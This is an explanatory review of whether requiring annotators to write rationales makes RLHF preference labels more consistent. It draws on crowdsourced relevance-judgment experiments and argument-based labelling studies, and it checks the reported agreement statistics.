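# Whether Written Rationales Make Preference Labels More Consistent

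## Preference labels, rationales and what consistency means

A preference label records which of two responses from an AI system a person judged better, and sometimes how much better. Companies that build chatbots collect large numbers of these labels from paid workers, called annotators, and train models on them. Annotators often disagree about the same pair of responses, and some change their answer when they see the pair again. One proposed remedy is to have annotators write a reason, or rationale, for each choice. Whether that makes the labels more consistent depends partly on what "consistent" means, and people use the word in at least four ways.

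Suppose someone asks a chatbot how to boil an egg with a soft yolk. Response A reads: "Six minutes in boiling water, then straight into cold water." Response B reads: "Lower the egg into boiling water and leave it for six to seven minutes, or a little longer if it is large and straight from the fridge. Cold water afterwards stops the cooking. Enjoy your breakfast!" An annotator who picks B and marks it "slightly better" produces one preference label.

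Such labels are mainly used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) divides RLHF into four steps. First, annotators rank responses. Second, the developer combines the rankings wherever several people judged the same responses. Third, the developer trains a reward model on the results to score any response. Fourth, the developer tunes the chatbot towards responses that score well. Some newer methods skip the reward model and train the chatbot directly on the labels.

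Noise in preference labels affects the scores a reward model learns. A common way to fit a reward model assumes that the chance of someone preferring response B to response A depends only on the gap between their scores: P(B over A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−gap)). If 90% of labels favour B, the fitted gap is ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2. If coin tosses replace a fifth of those labels, B's share drops to 82% and the gap to about 1.5. Random noise like this shrinks the gap without changing which response scores higher, but noise that systematically favours one response can give the wrong one the higher score.

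### What a rationale looks like

The annotator who picked B could give the reason in any of three forms. An excerpt rationale is a passage the annotator copies or highlights, here "a little longer if it is large and straight from the fridge". A free-text rationale is written in the annotator's own words, such as "B is chattier than I'd like, but my eggs are always cold and A would leave them runny." A tick-box reason comes from a fixed list, such as "more complete".

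The tick-box takes a second and is easy to compare across people, but it doesn't record that this annotator disliked B's tone. The excerpt shows which passage mattered but not why. Free text can record all of this, but it takes time to write and effort to read afterwards.

It also matters whether the requester (whoever commissions the labels) asks for the rationale before or after the label. A rationale written afterwards cannot change the choice, although an annotator who expects to be asked for one may read more carefully. It may also be a poor guide to what drove the choice. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) describes an experiment in which 50 online annotators compared AI responses and the researchers secretly swapped the chosen response for the rejected one, four times per person. Of the 50 annotators, 39 noticed none of the swaps. Some participants wrote justifications that fitted the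 response they had rejected. Others missed the swap but gave reasons that fitted their original choice, so not all the reasons were invented.

### Four things that people call consistency

Inter-annotator agreement is how often different people give the same pair the same label. Self-consistency is how often one person gives a pair the same label when they see it again. Accuracy is how often labels match gold labels, which the requester treats as correct, usually because an expert supplied them.

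Coherence is how well a person's labels fit together. If someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, their preferences are circular, and no set of scores can reproduce all three choices. A person whose choice flips when the two responses swap positions on the screen is reacting to position.

These measures can move in opposite directions. Suppose the requester wants brevity, so the gold label for the egg question is A. If every annotator picks the longer response, agreement, self-consistency and coherence on that pair are all perfect, but accuracy is zero. If each annotator instead thinks harder and settles on a personal standard, such as brevity or completeness, self-consistency rises but agreement may well fall, because people who used to waver now consistently apply different standards. Bored workers who always click the left-hand response will agree with each other when they see the same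 layout and give the same answer next week, but they will fail the order-swap test every time.

Careful annotators also contradict themselves when the format changes. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, recruited 33 annotators from a graduate computer science course to judge 720 pairs of responses from an Anthropic dataset. Each annotator compared the two responses in a pair and, at a different time, rated each response alone from 1 to 5. The stated preference matched the preference implied by the same person's ratings 60% of the time. Most mismatches involved a tie in one format, and the match rate rises to 88% if "no preference" is counted as compatible with either choice.

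### Correcting agreement for luck

Two people who toss coins will agree on half of all pairs. Kappa strips out this agreement by luck:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would give. Suppose two annotators agree on 73 of 100 pairs, and each picks the first response about half the time. The chance that both pick the first is 0.5 × 0.5, and the chance that both pick the second is the same, so chance agreement is 0.50 and kappa is (0.73 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or 0.46. If each instead picks the first response about 80% of the time, perhaps because it usually comes from a stronger model, chance agreement rises to 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. Kappa then drops to (0.73 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.16, although the annotators still agree on 73% of pairs.

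Agreement corrected for chance can be very low when the judgment is difficult. *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) reports that people who compared arguments for persuasiveness agreed 56.0% of the time, with a Krippendorff's alpha (a measure similar to kappa that can be used with more than two annotators) of 0.118.

Kappa can also mislead in the other direction. In the human checks for *PairPref* (2026), a benchmark about when chatbots should use what they remember of a user's preferences, one annotator accepted all 200 pairs of test items and the other accepted 199. Their raw agreement and the agreement expected by chance were both 99.5%, so kappa was exactly 0, but this doesn't mean they were guessing. When nearly every item gets the same label, chance agreement is so high that kappa can be low even if annotators almost always agree. A rise in kappa after a change of procedure may therefore come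 from a more even mix of labels, and readers can't rule this out if a study reports kappa without raw agreement.

### How asking for reasons could change the labels

Requiring written rationales could plausibly make preference labels more consistent in four ways, which need different tests.

One possible effect of requiring a rationale is that annotators read more closely. An annotator who must say something about the egg responses has to read B as far as the remark about the fridge. If annotators do read more closely, accuracy and self-consistency should improve, and agreement between annotators should improve where there is a right answer.

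Requiring written rationales can also improve the average label by driving away careless workers, without changing how any individual judges. Typing a reason takes time, so workers who are paid per item and click at random lose the most from it.

Requiring written rationales may lead annotators to give more weight to criteria that are easy to state. "B mentions cold eggs" is easy to write down, while "A sounds like someone who knows how to cook" is harder to defend, even if it is what the annotator felt. Annotators who rely on the same few easily stated criteria will agree more, but their labels may be further from what they would want in actual use.

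Finally, rationales let the requester filter the labels by discarding any whose rationale is blank, copied or irrelevant. This changes the dataset but not who the annotators are or how they choose. Filtering alone can raise measured agreement substantially. Dsouza and Kovatchev's annotators gave the same preference on 59% of pairs, with a kappa of 0.40 (in a version that gives partial credit for near misses). After the researchers dropped the pairs on which the two annotators were furthest apart, about 13% of the total, agreement rose to 67% and kappa to 0.64. This rise was almost guaranteed, since the filter removed disagreements. Filtering on the quality of rationales would be less circular, but any gain would still come from removing labels, not from annotators choosing more consistently.

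A fair experiment has to compare all the labels collected, before any cleaning, and count the people who quit. Otherwise, the effects of filtering or of a change in the workforce can be mistaken for better judgment.

### How unstable the labels are to begin with

Few preference datasets show the same pair to the same person twice, so evidence on self-consistency is limited. In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for self-consistency in two datasets that allow some check of it. In PRISM, people score chatbot responses on a 100-point scale. In *PluriHarms* (2026), annotators in the United States rate how harmful a prompt is from 0 to 100, without seeing a response. Neither dataset's scores are choices between two responses, so they provide only limited evidence about preference labels themselves.

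The researchers paired similar prompts that the same person had scored and called a pair inconsistent if the scores differed by 15 points or more. The median PRISM annotator was inconsistent on 56.4% of these pairs, and the median PluriHarms annotator on 36.7%.

The PRISM figure probably overstates the problem. Pairs were matched on prompts, and the paper's filtering table shows that only 65 of the 135 inconsistent pairs with identical prompts also had identical responses. Different answers to the same question may deserve different scores. The pooled PRISM rate also rises from 19.9% in the main analysis to about 55% in a robustness check that uses far more pairs.

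A stricter test leaves 44 cases in which someone scored the same response from the same model to the same prompt more than once, with gaps of 15 to 90 points. One person gave an ordinary reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues selected these cases for being inconsistent, so the cases suggest what causes the problem but not how common it is. The researchers classified the cases by their own reading of each one. They judged 25 to be "non-attitudes", answers from people who had no view and gave one because the form required it. They attributed another 14 to preferences that people form on the spot from whatever stands out.

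A person's rating can also change with the wording of a prompt. PluriHarms contains three pairs of prompts that the researchers judged to make the same request in different words. The same person's two ratings were within 15 points of each other in 70.8% of comparisons and more than 30 points apart in 16.7%. One annotator rated a request for help defeating a nuclear reactor's safety systems 100 in one phrasing and 0 in another.

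The paper's best-known finding, that filtering out inconsistent annotators flips the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts, needs more care. "Inconsistent" has a different meaning here, based on how much a person's ratings vary among prompts with the same theme. The researchers grouped the PluriHarms prompts by theme, measured each person's variation within a theme, and divided it by the variation in random sets of that person's ratings. They then drew five annotators at a time and took the majority verdict, with and without the more variable half of the pool. But a person with good judgment will also vary a lot within a theme, for example by rating a mild question about drugs at 5 and a request for a synthesis recipe at 95. The appendix gives the flips as counts, 17 prompts when only the steadier half votes and 11 when only the more variable half does, but does not show how those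 counts become 18.6%. The choice of annotators does change the verdict, and in a particular direction, since the steadier half rated prompts about 13 points more harmful on average. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would produce a better reward model.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a small test of how often people repeat their choices between two responses. Participants compared chatbot responses to their own past questions and could add optional notes. Ten of them came back after three days and judged 75 of the same comparisons with their earlier answers hidden. They preferred the same response 68.0% of the time. The figure was 73.9% where the original label was "much better" and 58.6% where it was "slightly better". Some of the changed answers may have been to "about the same", which was also an option. With ten people, the margin of error is at least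 ten points either way, but people with settled preferences would still be unlikely to produce these results.

Inconsistency of this size limits how often two people can agree. Suppose one person picks B on a given pair with probability p each time, another picks it with probability q, and all the picks are independent. Two labels from the first person match with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is 0.68 when p is 0.8. Labels from the two people match with probability pq + (1 − p)(1 − q), which equals the average of their two self-consistency rates minus (p − q)². In this model, therefore, two people cannot agree with each other more often than they agree with themselves on average. Some of the apparent difference in taste between annotators may come from each annotator's own inconsistency, and a dataset without repeated items cannot be used to separate the two.

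How consistently people judge responses depends on what they are asked. It is easier to give the same answer twice about how similar two responses are than about which one is preferable. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated the similarity of two responses on a five-point scale and later saw some pairs again in reverse order. No rating changed by more than one point.

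### When agreement is the wrong target

Even a real rise in agreement, with no filtering and no loss of workers, is an improvement only under some views of the annotators' role. Coyne distinguishes three. On the extension view, annotators stand in for the designers and should answer as the designers would. OpenAI's team took this view for InstructGPT, an early RLHF model, writing in 2022 that "we are aligning to our preferences", and it screened prospective annotators partly by how well they agreed with the researchers. On the evidence view, annotators tell the designers things they don't already know. On the authority view, a representative group of annotators has a right to decide how the system behaves, somewhat as a legislature does, whether or not there is a correct answer.

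Agreement between annotators is a sensible check under the extension view, and also when annotators supply evidence about a fact, such as whether a medication dose is right, because people who track the same fact should converge. Coyne argues that it is inappropriate under the authority view, and when the evidence concerns what a population thinks, for example about offensive language. In those cases some disagreement is label variation, meaning differences between defensible readings, and a procedure that removes it removes part of what the developer set out to collect.

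If a rationale requirement makes labels more consistent by pushing everyone towards criteria that are easy to put into words, a developer on the extension view may be content, particularly if those criteria are the ones in the guidelines. But a developer who wants a cross-section of the public loses judgments based on criteria that are harder to express. That developer should also worry about who leaves, since a writing task may drive off people who write slowly or in a second language along with the careless.

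Coyne suggests another source of the noise, though his argument is conceptual and he reports no measurements. Annotators are often told to make sure that responses are helpful or harmless, but not by whose standard, and he thinks this may partly explain why agreement is so often low. If he is right, specifying the standard would remove some of the disagreement even without rationales.

Self-consistency is a safer goal, because a person who picks A on Monday and B from the same pair on Thursday gives the developer little to generalize from, treat as evidence or follow as an instruction. But it is not enough. As Ghafouri and colleagues point out, an annotator who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will look perfectly reliable on repeated items, even if the requester meant something closer to "kind". A sentence of free text might reveal this difference in interpretation, but more repeats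 would not.

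## Experiments that require a rationale with each label

The most direct test of rationales is to have people label the same items with and without them, then compare only the labels. *Why Is That Relevant?* (McDonnell, Lease and colleagues, 2016) reported a test of this kind, and *Annotator Rationales for Labeling Tasks in Crowdsourcing* (Kutlu, McDonnell and colleagues, 2020) extended the analysis. The workers judged whether web pages were relevant to a search; they did not judge AI responses.

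The researchers took 700 pages, covering 43 search topics, from TREC, a series of search-engine evaluations run by the US standards agency NIST. TREC's assessors had already graded the pages, and the researchers used those grades as gold labels. They recruited workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, without screening them or using test questions. Each worker saw a search query and a short description of what the searcher wanted, opened the page, and rated it definitely not relevant, probably not relevant, probably relevant or definitely relevant.

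In one version of the task, workers only rated the page. In a second, they also had to give an excerpt rationale, two or three sentences copied from the page to support the rating. If the text didn't help, for instance because the searcher wanted pictures, workers could type a fixed phrase instead, which they did about 10% of the time. Five workers rated every page in each of these versions, which gives 3,500 labels per version, from about 415 people. In another version, later workers reviewed an earlier worker's label and excerpt.

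For scoring, the researchers merged the four ratings into either two categories (relevant or not) or three (not relevant, relevant and highly relevant, to match TREC's grades). The results below do not take the content of the excerpts into account.

| Measure | Without rationales | With rationales |
|---|---|---|
| Kappa between workers, two categories | 0.61 | 0.79 |
| Kappa between workers, three categories | 0.36 | 0.59 |
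| Accuracy of a single label, two categories | 65% | 80% |
| Accuracy of a single label, three categories | 47% | 64% |
| Accuracy of five labels combined, two categories | 86% | 92% |
| Accuracy of five labels combined, three categories | 75% | 84% |

The combined figures use the Dawid-Skene method, which estimates each worker's error rate from how well their labels agree with other workers' and gives more weight to reliable workers. A simple majority vote did almost as well, with 84% and 92% in two categories.

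A single label with an excerpt was right 80% of the time, not far below a majority vote of five labels without excerpts. Rationales improved accuracy by 15 points with one label per item but by only 6 with five labels combined, because combining labels already removes many of the same mistakes.

The workers saw the live versions of the pages, years after TREC graded them. This probably did little harm, since one of the researchers rated 200 of the live pages without looking at TREC's grades and matched them 95% of the time in two categories.

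### Better judgment or different workers

Both versions used the same pages, so the pages cannot explain the difference in accuracy, but differences between the workers may. People on Mechanical Turk choose their own tasks, and neither paper describes assigning them to a version at random. Someone who wants to click through pages quickly will prefer the version that doesn't require copying.

Self-selection could produce the whole gap in single-label accuracy. Suppose careful workers are right 85% of the time and workers who click at random are right 50% of the time. If the random clickers supply 57% of the labels, overall accuracy is 65%. If their share falls to 14%, accuracy rises to 80%, even though no worker has become more careful.

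The pay may have encouraged this. Both papers report that the researchers paid five cents per page for either version because experienced workers took almost the same time on each. But workers took longer to become quick at the excerpt version, so at first it paid less for their time. Kutlu and colleagues acknowledge that some people may have avoided, abandoned or rushed it, and leave the question to future work. Neither paper reports how many people started each version and gave up.

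A pilot paid ten cents for the excerpt version and five for the other, and covered 70 pages with eight labels per page in each version. McDonnell and colleagues say that it showed essentially the same trends, though they don't give its figures. If so, equal pay cannot be the only cause. There is also some doubt about what the main experiment paid. *Crowd vs. Expert* (Kutlu, McDonnell and colleagues, 2018) describes cutting the price from ten cents to five for a follow-up, which would mean that the original excerpt task paid ten.

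In the 2020 paper, Kutlu and colleagues checked whether the excerpt version had attracted a larger share of experienced workers (those who completed at least 20 tasks). They had lost some of the data and could use only 43% of the labels. In this subset, experienced workers supplied 75% of the labels without rationales and 78% of those with rationales, so the mix was similar. Accuracy was higher with rationales in both groups, at 78.5% versus 63% for experienced workers and 74.7% versus 61.5% for the others.

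The remaining data are not a random sample, since experienced workers supplied only about half the labels in the full experiment. A bigger problem is that experienced workers aren't necessarily careful. Without rationales they were barely more accurate than newcomers, as one would expect if some of them had mainly learned to click quickly. The check makes it unlikely that experience explains the gap, but it doesn't establish whether the same kind of people read more closely or a different kind of people did the work.

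About 8% of workers, some 33 people per version, supplied roughly half the labels, at around 50 each. This makes small differences uncertain but is unlikely to explain a 15-point gap. If workers' accuracy varied with a standard deviation of 20 points, chance differences in which workers took part would give the gap a standard error of about three points.

Dawid-Skene combines labels while giving less weight to unreliable workers. Using it instead of a majority vote raised two-category accuracy from 84% to 86% without rationales but left it at 92% with them. Kutlu and colleagues take this as a sign that the excerpt requirement had already kept out some poor labels. That may well be right, but the result would look the same whether careless workers had left or started to read.

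A requester who hires from an open marketplace may not mind which of these happened, because the labels improve either way. It matters much more to a company with screened and salaried annotators. If most of the gain came from driving off people who click at random, a team that has no such people would gain little.

### Checking the kappas against the accuracies

The reported kappas are also hard to reconcile with the reported accuracies. A majority vote can improve on single labels only where workers disagree, so a large gain from voting implies substantial disagreement, which limits how high kappa can be.

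Suppose each page has five labels, each from one of two categories, and the majority label is used. If three labels are right and two are wrong, the majority vote raises accuracy from an average of 0.6 to 1, a gain of 0.4. In this case, six of the ten pairs of labels disagree.

| Labels right and wrong | Accuracy gained by voting | Share of pairs that disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 5 and 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 and 1 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
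| 3 and 2 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 2 and 3 | −0.4 | 0.6 |
| 1 and 4 | −0.2 | 0.4 |
| 0 and 5 | 0 | 0 |

Pages split 3–2 have the lowest ratio of disagreement to accuracy gained from voting, at 0.6 / 0.4, or 1.5. Averaged over all pages, disagreement must therefore be at least 1.5 times the gain from voting.

The researchers used Fleiss' kappa, a version for more than two annotators. With two categories, the chance agreement in its formula is never below 0.5. Since kappa equals 1 minus the observed disagreement divided by the disagreement expected by chance, it follows that:

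kappa ≤ 1 − (1.5 × gain) / 0.5 = 1 − 3 × gain

Without rationales, voting raised accuracy from 65% to 84%, a gain of 19 percentage points, so kappa can be at most 0.43. With rationales, voting raised accuracy from 80% to 92%, a gain of 12 points, so kappa can be at most 0.64. The papers report kappas of 0.61 and 0.79, both above these limits.

The researchers, however, counted votes on the original four-point scale and merged the categories into two afterwards, which can give a page the right label even when most workers are wrong. Suppose a relevant page gets two votes for "definitely relevant", two for "probably not relevant" and one for "definitely not relevant". Three of the five workers are wrong, but the top two answers are tied and "definitely relevant" may win. If it does, the vote is 0.6 more accurate than the average worker, while 0.6 of the pairs of workers disagree on the merged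 labels.

If every disagreement took this convenient form, the ceiling would be 1 − 2 × gain, or 0.62 without rationales and 0.76 with them. The reported 0.61 would fall just below its ceiling, but only if nearly a third of all pages produced a lucky tie. The reported 0.79 would still exceed its ceiling.

The papers also report kappas between workers and the gold labels, and some of these are too low for the labels' accuracy. TREC graded 54% of the pages as relevant. With that split, labels that are right 80% of the time must have a kappa of at least 0.58, however the errors are divided between relevant and nonrelevant pages, but the papers report 0.51.

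At least some of these figures must be wrong, unless the researchers calculated them in a way that neither paper explains. The rise in agreement from 0.61 to 0.79 is therefore not a reliable measure of the effect of rationales.

Agreement probably still rose despite the mismatch. Single-label accuracy comes from a direct comparison with the gold labels, and the surviving 43% of the data also show a gap of about 15 points. More accurate workers usually agree more often. If two workers are each right 65% of the time and their errors are independent, they agree on 0.65² + 0.35², or 54.5%, of pages. With balanced categories, that is a kappa of about 0.09. If they are each right 80% of the time, they agree on 68% of pages, for a kappa of about 0.36. Real workers tend to get the same hard pages wrong, which would raise both figures but probably not eliminate the gain.

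### Using the excerpts to filter labels

The researchers also tried using the excerpts to decide which labels to count, because they expected workers who judged a page accurately to tend to copy the same passage. Their more successful method scores how much text each pair of excerpts shares, from 0 to 1. It rounds the page's highest score down to the nearest tenth and keeps only the labels whose excerpts have a score at least that high with another excerpt. It then takes a vote among the remaining labels.

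Suppose five workers judge whether a rescue centre's page is relevant to someone who wants to adopt a dog. Two rate it relevant and copy almost the same sentences about adoption fees, so their excerpts have a similarity of 0.87. The other three rate it not relevant. One copies the cookie notice, another copies the gift shop's opening hours, and the third pastes in text from a different page. No other pair of excerpts has a similarity above 0.3, so the cut-off is 0.8 and only the two "relevant" labels are kept. This changes the majority label from "not relevant", by 3–2, to "relevant", by 2–0.

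In the original experiment, this filter raised the accuracy of the combined labels from 92% to 96% in two categories and from 84% to 91% in three. A simpler rule, which keeps the three labels with the most similar excerpts, reached 93% and 91%. These gains come from filtering, so they don't show that the workers judged any better.

The filter could go wrong. If the three careless workers had all copied the page's opening line, their excerpts would have matched, and the filter would have thrown out the two careful labels.

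Irrelevant pages may cause more trouble, because no single passage proves that a page has nothing about adopting dogs. Careful workers who reject such a page may copy different text, while those who wrongly accept it all copy the sentence that misled them. The excerpts that Kutlu and colleagues show for rejected pages include placeholder Latin, a programming error message and "N/A".

The filter lowered accuracy when the team used it again in the 2018 follow-up. Workers supplied 24,955 labels for 4,991 pages on 50 topics from a later TREC evaluation. Majority voting matched the gold labels on 79.9% of pages without the filter and 77.9% with it. With Dawid-Skene, accuracy fell from 79.8% to 74.9%. In their 2020 paper, Kutlu and colleagues suggest that differences in study design may explain the reversal, but don't say which ones.

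### What happened to agreement in the follow-up

The 2018 study shows how much the results of a rationale task can vary. It is not a second test of whether rationales help, because all the workers had to supply excerpts.

Kutlu and colleagues report that all five labels matched the gold label on 35.5% of pages, four on 24.9%, three on 19.6%, two on 11.7%, one on 6.3% and none on 2.0%. These figures mean that a single label was right about 73% of the time and that two workers agreed on about 69% of pages. Since about half of the labels were "relevant", kappa was about 0.37, far below the 0.61 that the 2016 paper reports for workers who gave no rationales.

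The follow-up used different pages, a different grading scale for the gold labels, and a different way of showing the pages on screen, so a direct comparison would be unfair to it. Even so, a requester can't assume that labels with excerpts will come close to a kappa of 0.79.

The order of the work also had a large effect on accuracy. On 370 of the pages, the majority was right 67.3% of the time when workers jumped from topic to topic, as in the original experiment, and 78.1% of the time when they finished one topic before starting the next. Workers gave excerpts in both cases, so rationales do not explain this gain of nearly 11 points. In the original experiment, rationales raised the accuracy of a five-person majority by 8 points.

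The excerpt requirement also didn't keep careless workers out. In the follow-up, 11.5% of the labels had an excerpt from a page other than the one the worker was supposed to judge. On one topic, folk remedies for a sore throat, the researchers identified 184 of the 500 labels as spam. A program can catch most labels of this kind by checking whether the excerpt appears on the page. This seems a safer use of excerpts than the overlap filter, because it doesn't penalise workers for choosing a different passage from everyone else.

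### Other comparisons

An older experiment came close to requiring an excerpt. According to Kutlu and colleagues, Hosseini and colleagues (2012) had workers judge pages for relevance in a simple version of the task and a more elaborate one, in which they had to type the first word of the sentence that decided their judgment. With three labels per page, accuracy was 82% in the elaborate version and 75% in the simple one. But the elaborate version also had an extra test question and advertised the topic in advance to attract people who knew about it, so typing the word may explain only part of the difference. If it explains much of it, the main benefit of an excerpt may be that it makes people open the page and read it, and a requester could get that benefit with less copying.

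The results for free-text rationales are less encouraging. In *Revolt* (Chang, Amershi and Kamar, 2017), a study of image labelling, workers labelled items, explained their choices where they disagreed with others, and then reviewed one another's explanations. Kutlu and colleagues summarise the result as showing that asking for explanations did not by itself increase accuracy.

This is not very surprising, since the workers were explaining labels they had already given. Chang and colleagues also focused mainly on vague guidelines, which lead people to interpret the same category differently. Two workers can each give a good reason for their interpretation and still disagree.

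Drapeau and colleagues (2016) had workers justify their answers in a language task and then reconsider them after seeing an argument for the opposite answer. According to Kutlu and colleagues, the full procedure generally raised accuracy, but spending the same money on more labels raised it further. Because workers also saw an opposing argument, this result doesn't isolate the effect of giving a reason.

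*A Pilot Study on Annotation Interfaces for Summary Comparisons* (Gooding, Werner and Cărbune, 2023) comes closer to preference labels. Six trained annotators at Google compared web article summaries, most of which were written by language models. In the old interface, they picked the best of five summaries, and the average kappa between annotators was 0.59. In the new one, they could highlight words in the article and the summaries, and they ranked as many of the best summaries as they liked. The average kappa on their top choice fell to 0.46.

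This is weak evidence against excerpt rationales, because highlighting was optional and served mainly as a search tool. Selecting a word lit up every other place it appeared. The annotators completed about 1,500 comparisons in the new interface and highlighted 1,836 words, little more than one per comparison. One annotator never highlighted anything and was also the only one whose average agreement with the others didn't fall, but one person is too few to draw a conclusion from.

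The ranking task was also harder than picking a single winner, and the annotators had used the old interface for six months. Average kappa recovered to 0.52 over the last 100 annotations, which suggests that unfamiliarity was part of the problem. The drop of 0.13 is still a reason for caution when adding a rationale box to an existing tool, because changes made to the layout or the question at the same time could easily hide the effect of the rationales or be mistaken for it.

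### From relevance to preference

Many disagreements about relevance seem to come from mistakes that closer reading could fix. For the 2018 study, Kutlu and colleagues examined 1,000 labels on 200 pages where the majority of workers had contradicted the gold label. They attributed 36.7% of the labels to worker error, and in about four-fifths of those cases the worker had missed relevant content or misunderstood the topic. They attributed only 5.6% to a different idea of what counts as relevant. These are the researchers' own interpretations, and the pages were unusually contentious, but the results fit the idea that requiring an excerpt helps by making people look for evidence.

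Some preference labels depend on the same kind of search. If one of two medical answers gives a dangerous dose halfway down, an annotator who has to quote from each answer is more likely to notice it. Many other choices depend on how much weight a person gives to features everyone has already seen, such as tone and length, so the annotator has nothing left to find.

Workers who find the same evidence can still disagree about whether a page is relevant. In the 2018 study, four workers judged one page for the query "How do you identify a Norway Spruce?" and copied excerpts that included the same description of the tree. Two rated the page definitely relevant, one probably relevant and one probably not relevant. The last worker's excerpt shows that they had read the right passage, but supplying it didn't bring their rating into line with the others, and it isn't clear that it should have.

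An excerpt requirement could also bias preference labels. Annotators can quote what a response contains more easily than what it leaves out. In the egg example, an annotator who prefers the longer response can copy its remark about eggs from the fridge, but one who prefers the shorter response for its brevity has no sentence in it to quote. Workers who rejected web pages had the same problem. If annotators choose whichever response is easier to justify, longer responses may gain an unfair advantage.

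Rationales look more promising for preferences than for relevance in one respect, because gains in the relevance experiment were largest for single labels and preference datasets often have only one label per comparison. Gooding and colleagues note that Stiennon and colleagues (2020), who built an early RLHF dataset from comparisons of summaries, collected about one label per item so that they could cover more items. Such a dataset has no other votes to cancel out a careless choice, so making each annotator more careful helps more. The size of the benefit depends on how careless the annotators were to begin with, and trained annotators probably have less room to improve than an unscreened crowd.

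The relevance experiment also had gold labels to measure accuracy against. Agreement and accuracy rose together, so the workers appear to have converged on better answers. The gold labels are imperfect, however. After re-reading the 200 contested pages in the 2018 study, the researchers disagreed with TREC's grade on 48.5% of them, but they still thought the grade was reasonable for nearly half of those pages.

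Most preference labels have nothing comparable to check them against, so a rise in agreement would not show whether annotators were reading more carefully or just relying on the same easily stated reasons. Disagreement can also be useful. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (2024) cites research in which tracking disagreement improved models' performance, brought out minority views and exposed ambiguous tasks. An experiment on preferences would therefore need a measure of success other than agreement, such as whether annotators who have to give reasons are more likely to make the same choice again a week later.

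## Experiments in which annotators read and answer each other's reasons

A requester can show annotators' written reasons to other annotators. Someone who reads a colleague's reason may spot a mistake and correct it, or may just go along with the colleague. Agreement rises either way, but only corrections make the labels more accurate. Gold labels can help distinguish correction from conformity. Most of the experiments on this question had gold labels, but preference datasets usually don't.

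### Checking another worker's label

McDonnell and colleagues also ran a two-stage version of their relevance task. One worker rated a web page and copied an excerpt to support the rating. Four reviewers then saw the page, the rating and the excerpt, which the instructions attributed to a man called Tom. Each reviewer said whether they agreed with Tom, gave a new rating if they didn't, and explained why in their own words.

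The excerpts workers copied sometimes revealed mistakes in their ratings. For a search about adopting dogs, one worker chose "definitely not relevant" but copied a passage that invited readers to view rescue dogs and adoption fees. The reviewer noticed the mismatch and changed the rating to "definitely relevant". Another reviewer lowered a page's rating because the site was Australian and the searcher was probably American, although nothing in the description of the search indicated that she was in America.

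The first worker was wrong on 22% of pages. Reviewers corrected the label on 18% of pages, or 82% of the errors, and turned no correct label into a wrong one. These figures seem to describe the combined vote of one worker and four reviewers, since they imply the 96% accuracy that the paper reports for that group. With a single reviewer, accuracy was 85%. Five workers who gave excerpts without seeing each other's labels reached 92% when combined, so reviewing was more accurate for the same number of judgments.

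The two-stage task had a kappa of 0.85, but the reviewers weren't independent, because all the reviewers of a page started from the same rating. Suppose each reviewer, without reading the page, copies that rating with probability c and otherwise tosses a coin. Two reviewers both copy it on c² of pages and agree on half of the rest, so with balanced categories their kappa is c². If they copied the rating 92% of the time, their kappa would be about 0.85.

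The accuracy figures rule out the possibility that reviewers copied Tom, since copying would have left his errors in place. But the kappa is doubtful. If a single reviewer is right 85% of the time and the combined vote is right 96% of the time, then under ordinary majority voting the reviewers must disagree often enough to keep their kappa below about 0.71. The experiment also can't show whether the excerpt mattered, because no group of reviewers saw Tom's rating without it.

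### What writing a reason does on its own

In *MicroTalk*, Drapeau, Chilton and colleagues (2016) made writing reasons and reading them separate steps. Mechanical Turk workers decided whether a sentence showed that a named person had lived in a named place. The rules were easy to get wrong. For example, a national official counted as having lived in the country, but someone who only worked in a city didn't count as having lived there.

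Workers answered true or false, typed a reason, then read an argument for the opposite answer and either kept or changed their answer. The 116 workers who completed these steps were right 66% of the time before they reconsidered and 71% afterwards. Another 51 workers only gave answers and were right 59% of the time. At face value, writing reasons added 7 percentage points and reading counter-arguments added 5.

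Writing reasons may not explain the whole 7-point gap. Workers gave each reason after answering, so writing could help only if they answered more carefully because they expected to give a reason, or if they learned the rules as they went. If they finished all three steps on one sentence before starting the next, they could also have learned from the counter-arguments about earlier sentences. They could also earn bonuses for good arguments and for correct answers after reconsidering. Drapeau and colleagues acknowledge that they can't completely separate the effects of the steps or rule out a difference in who took part. But the comparison group had written reasons during training, which may have narrowed the gap.

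Chen, Bragg and colleagues (2019) provide a rough second test in *Cicero*, using mostly the same sentences, although they didn't design it as one. One group of workers had to justify every answer, while workers in the other group wrote a reason only if nobody before them had given the same answer. The two groups' accuracy before any argument did not differ significantly. With only 9 to 16 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a 7-point effect, but it offers no support for one.

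### What a counter-argument does

In an early version of MicroTalk, almost as many workers gave up correct answers because of bad arguments as gave up wrong answers because of good ones. With two possible answers, every switch either fixes an error or creates one. If a share r of workers switch, and a share s of those switches end on the correct answer, accuracy changes by r × (2s − 1). If s is 0.5, accuracy stays the same however many workers switch.

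More persuasive arguments seem to have made workers change their answers more often without making those changes more likely to be correct. Workers changed their answer 20% of the time after reading another worker's argument and 46% of the time after reading one written by the researchers. The share of changes that ended on the correct answer didn't differ significantly. Accuracy was 71% with the workers' arguments and 80% with the researchers', but this difference wasn't statistically significant. Persuasive arguments can raise or lower accuracy, depending on whether most of the changes they cause are corrections or errors.

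The counter-arguments in the main experiment came from workers who had been most accurate on the other sentences. A requester without gold labels couldn't choose counter-arguments this way.

Argument produced more accurate labels than voting on the difficult sentences the researchers had picked. Extra votes never raised accuracy above 65%, because most workers made the same mistakes, while the full MicroTalk procedure reached 84% for the same spending per sentence.

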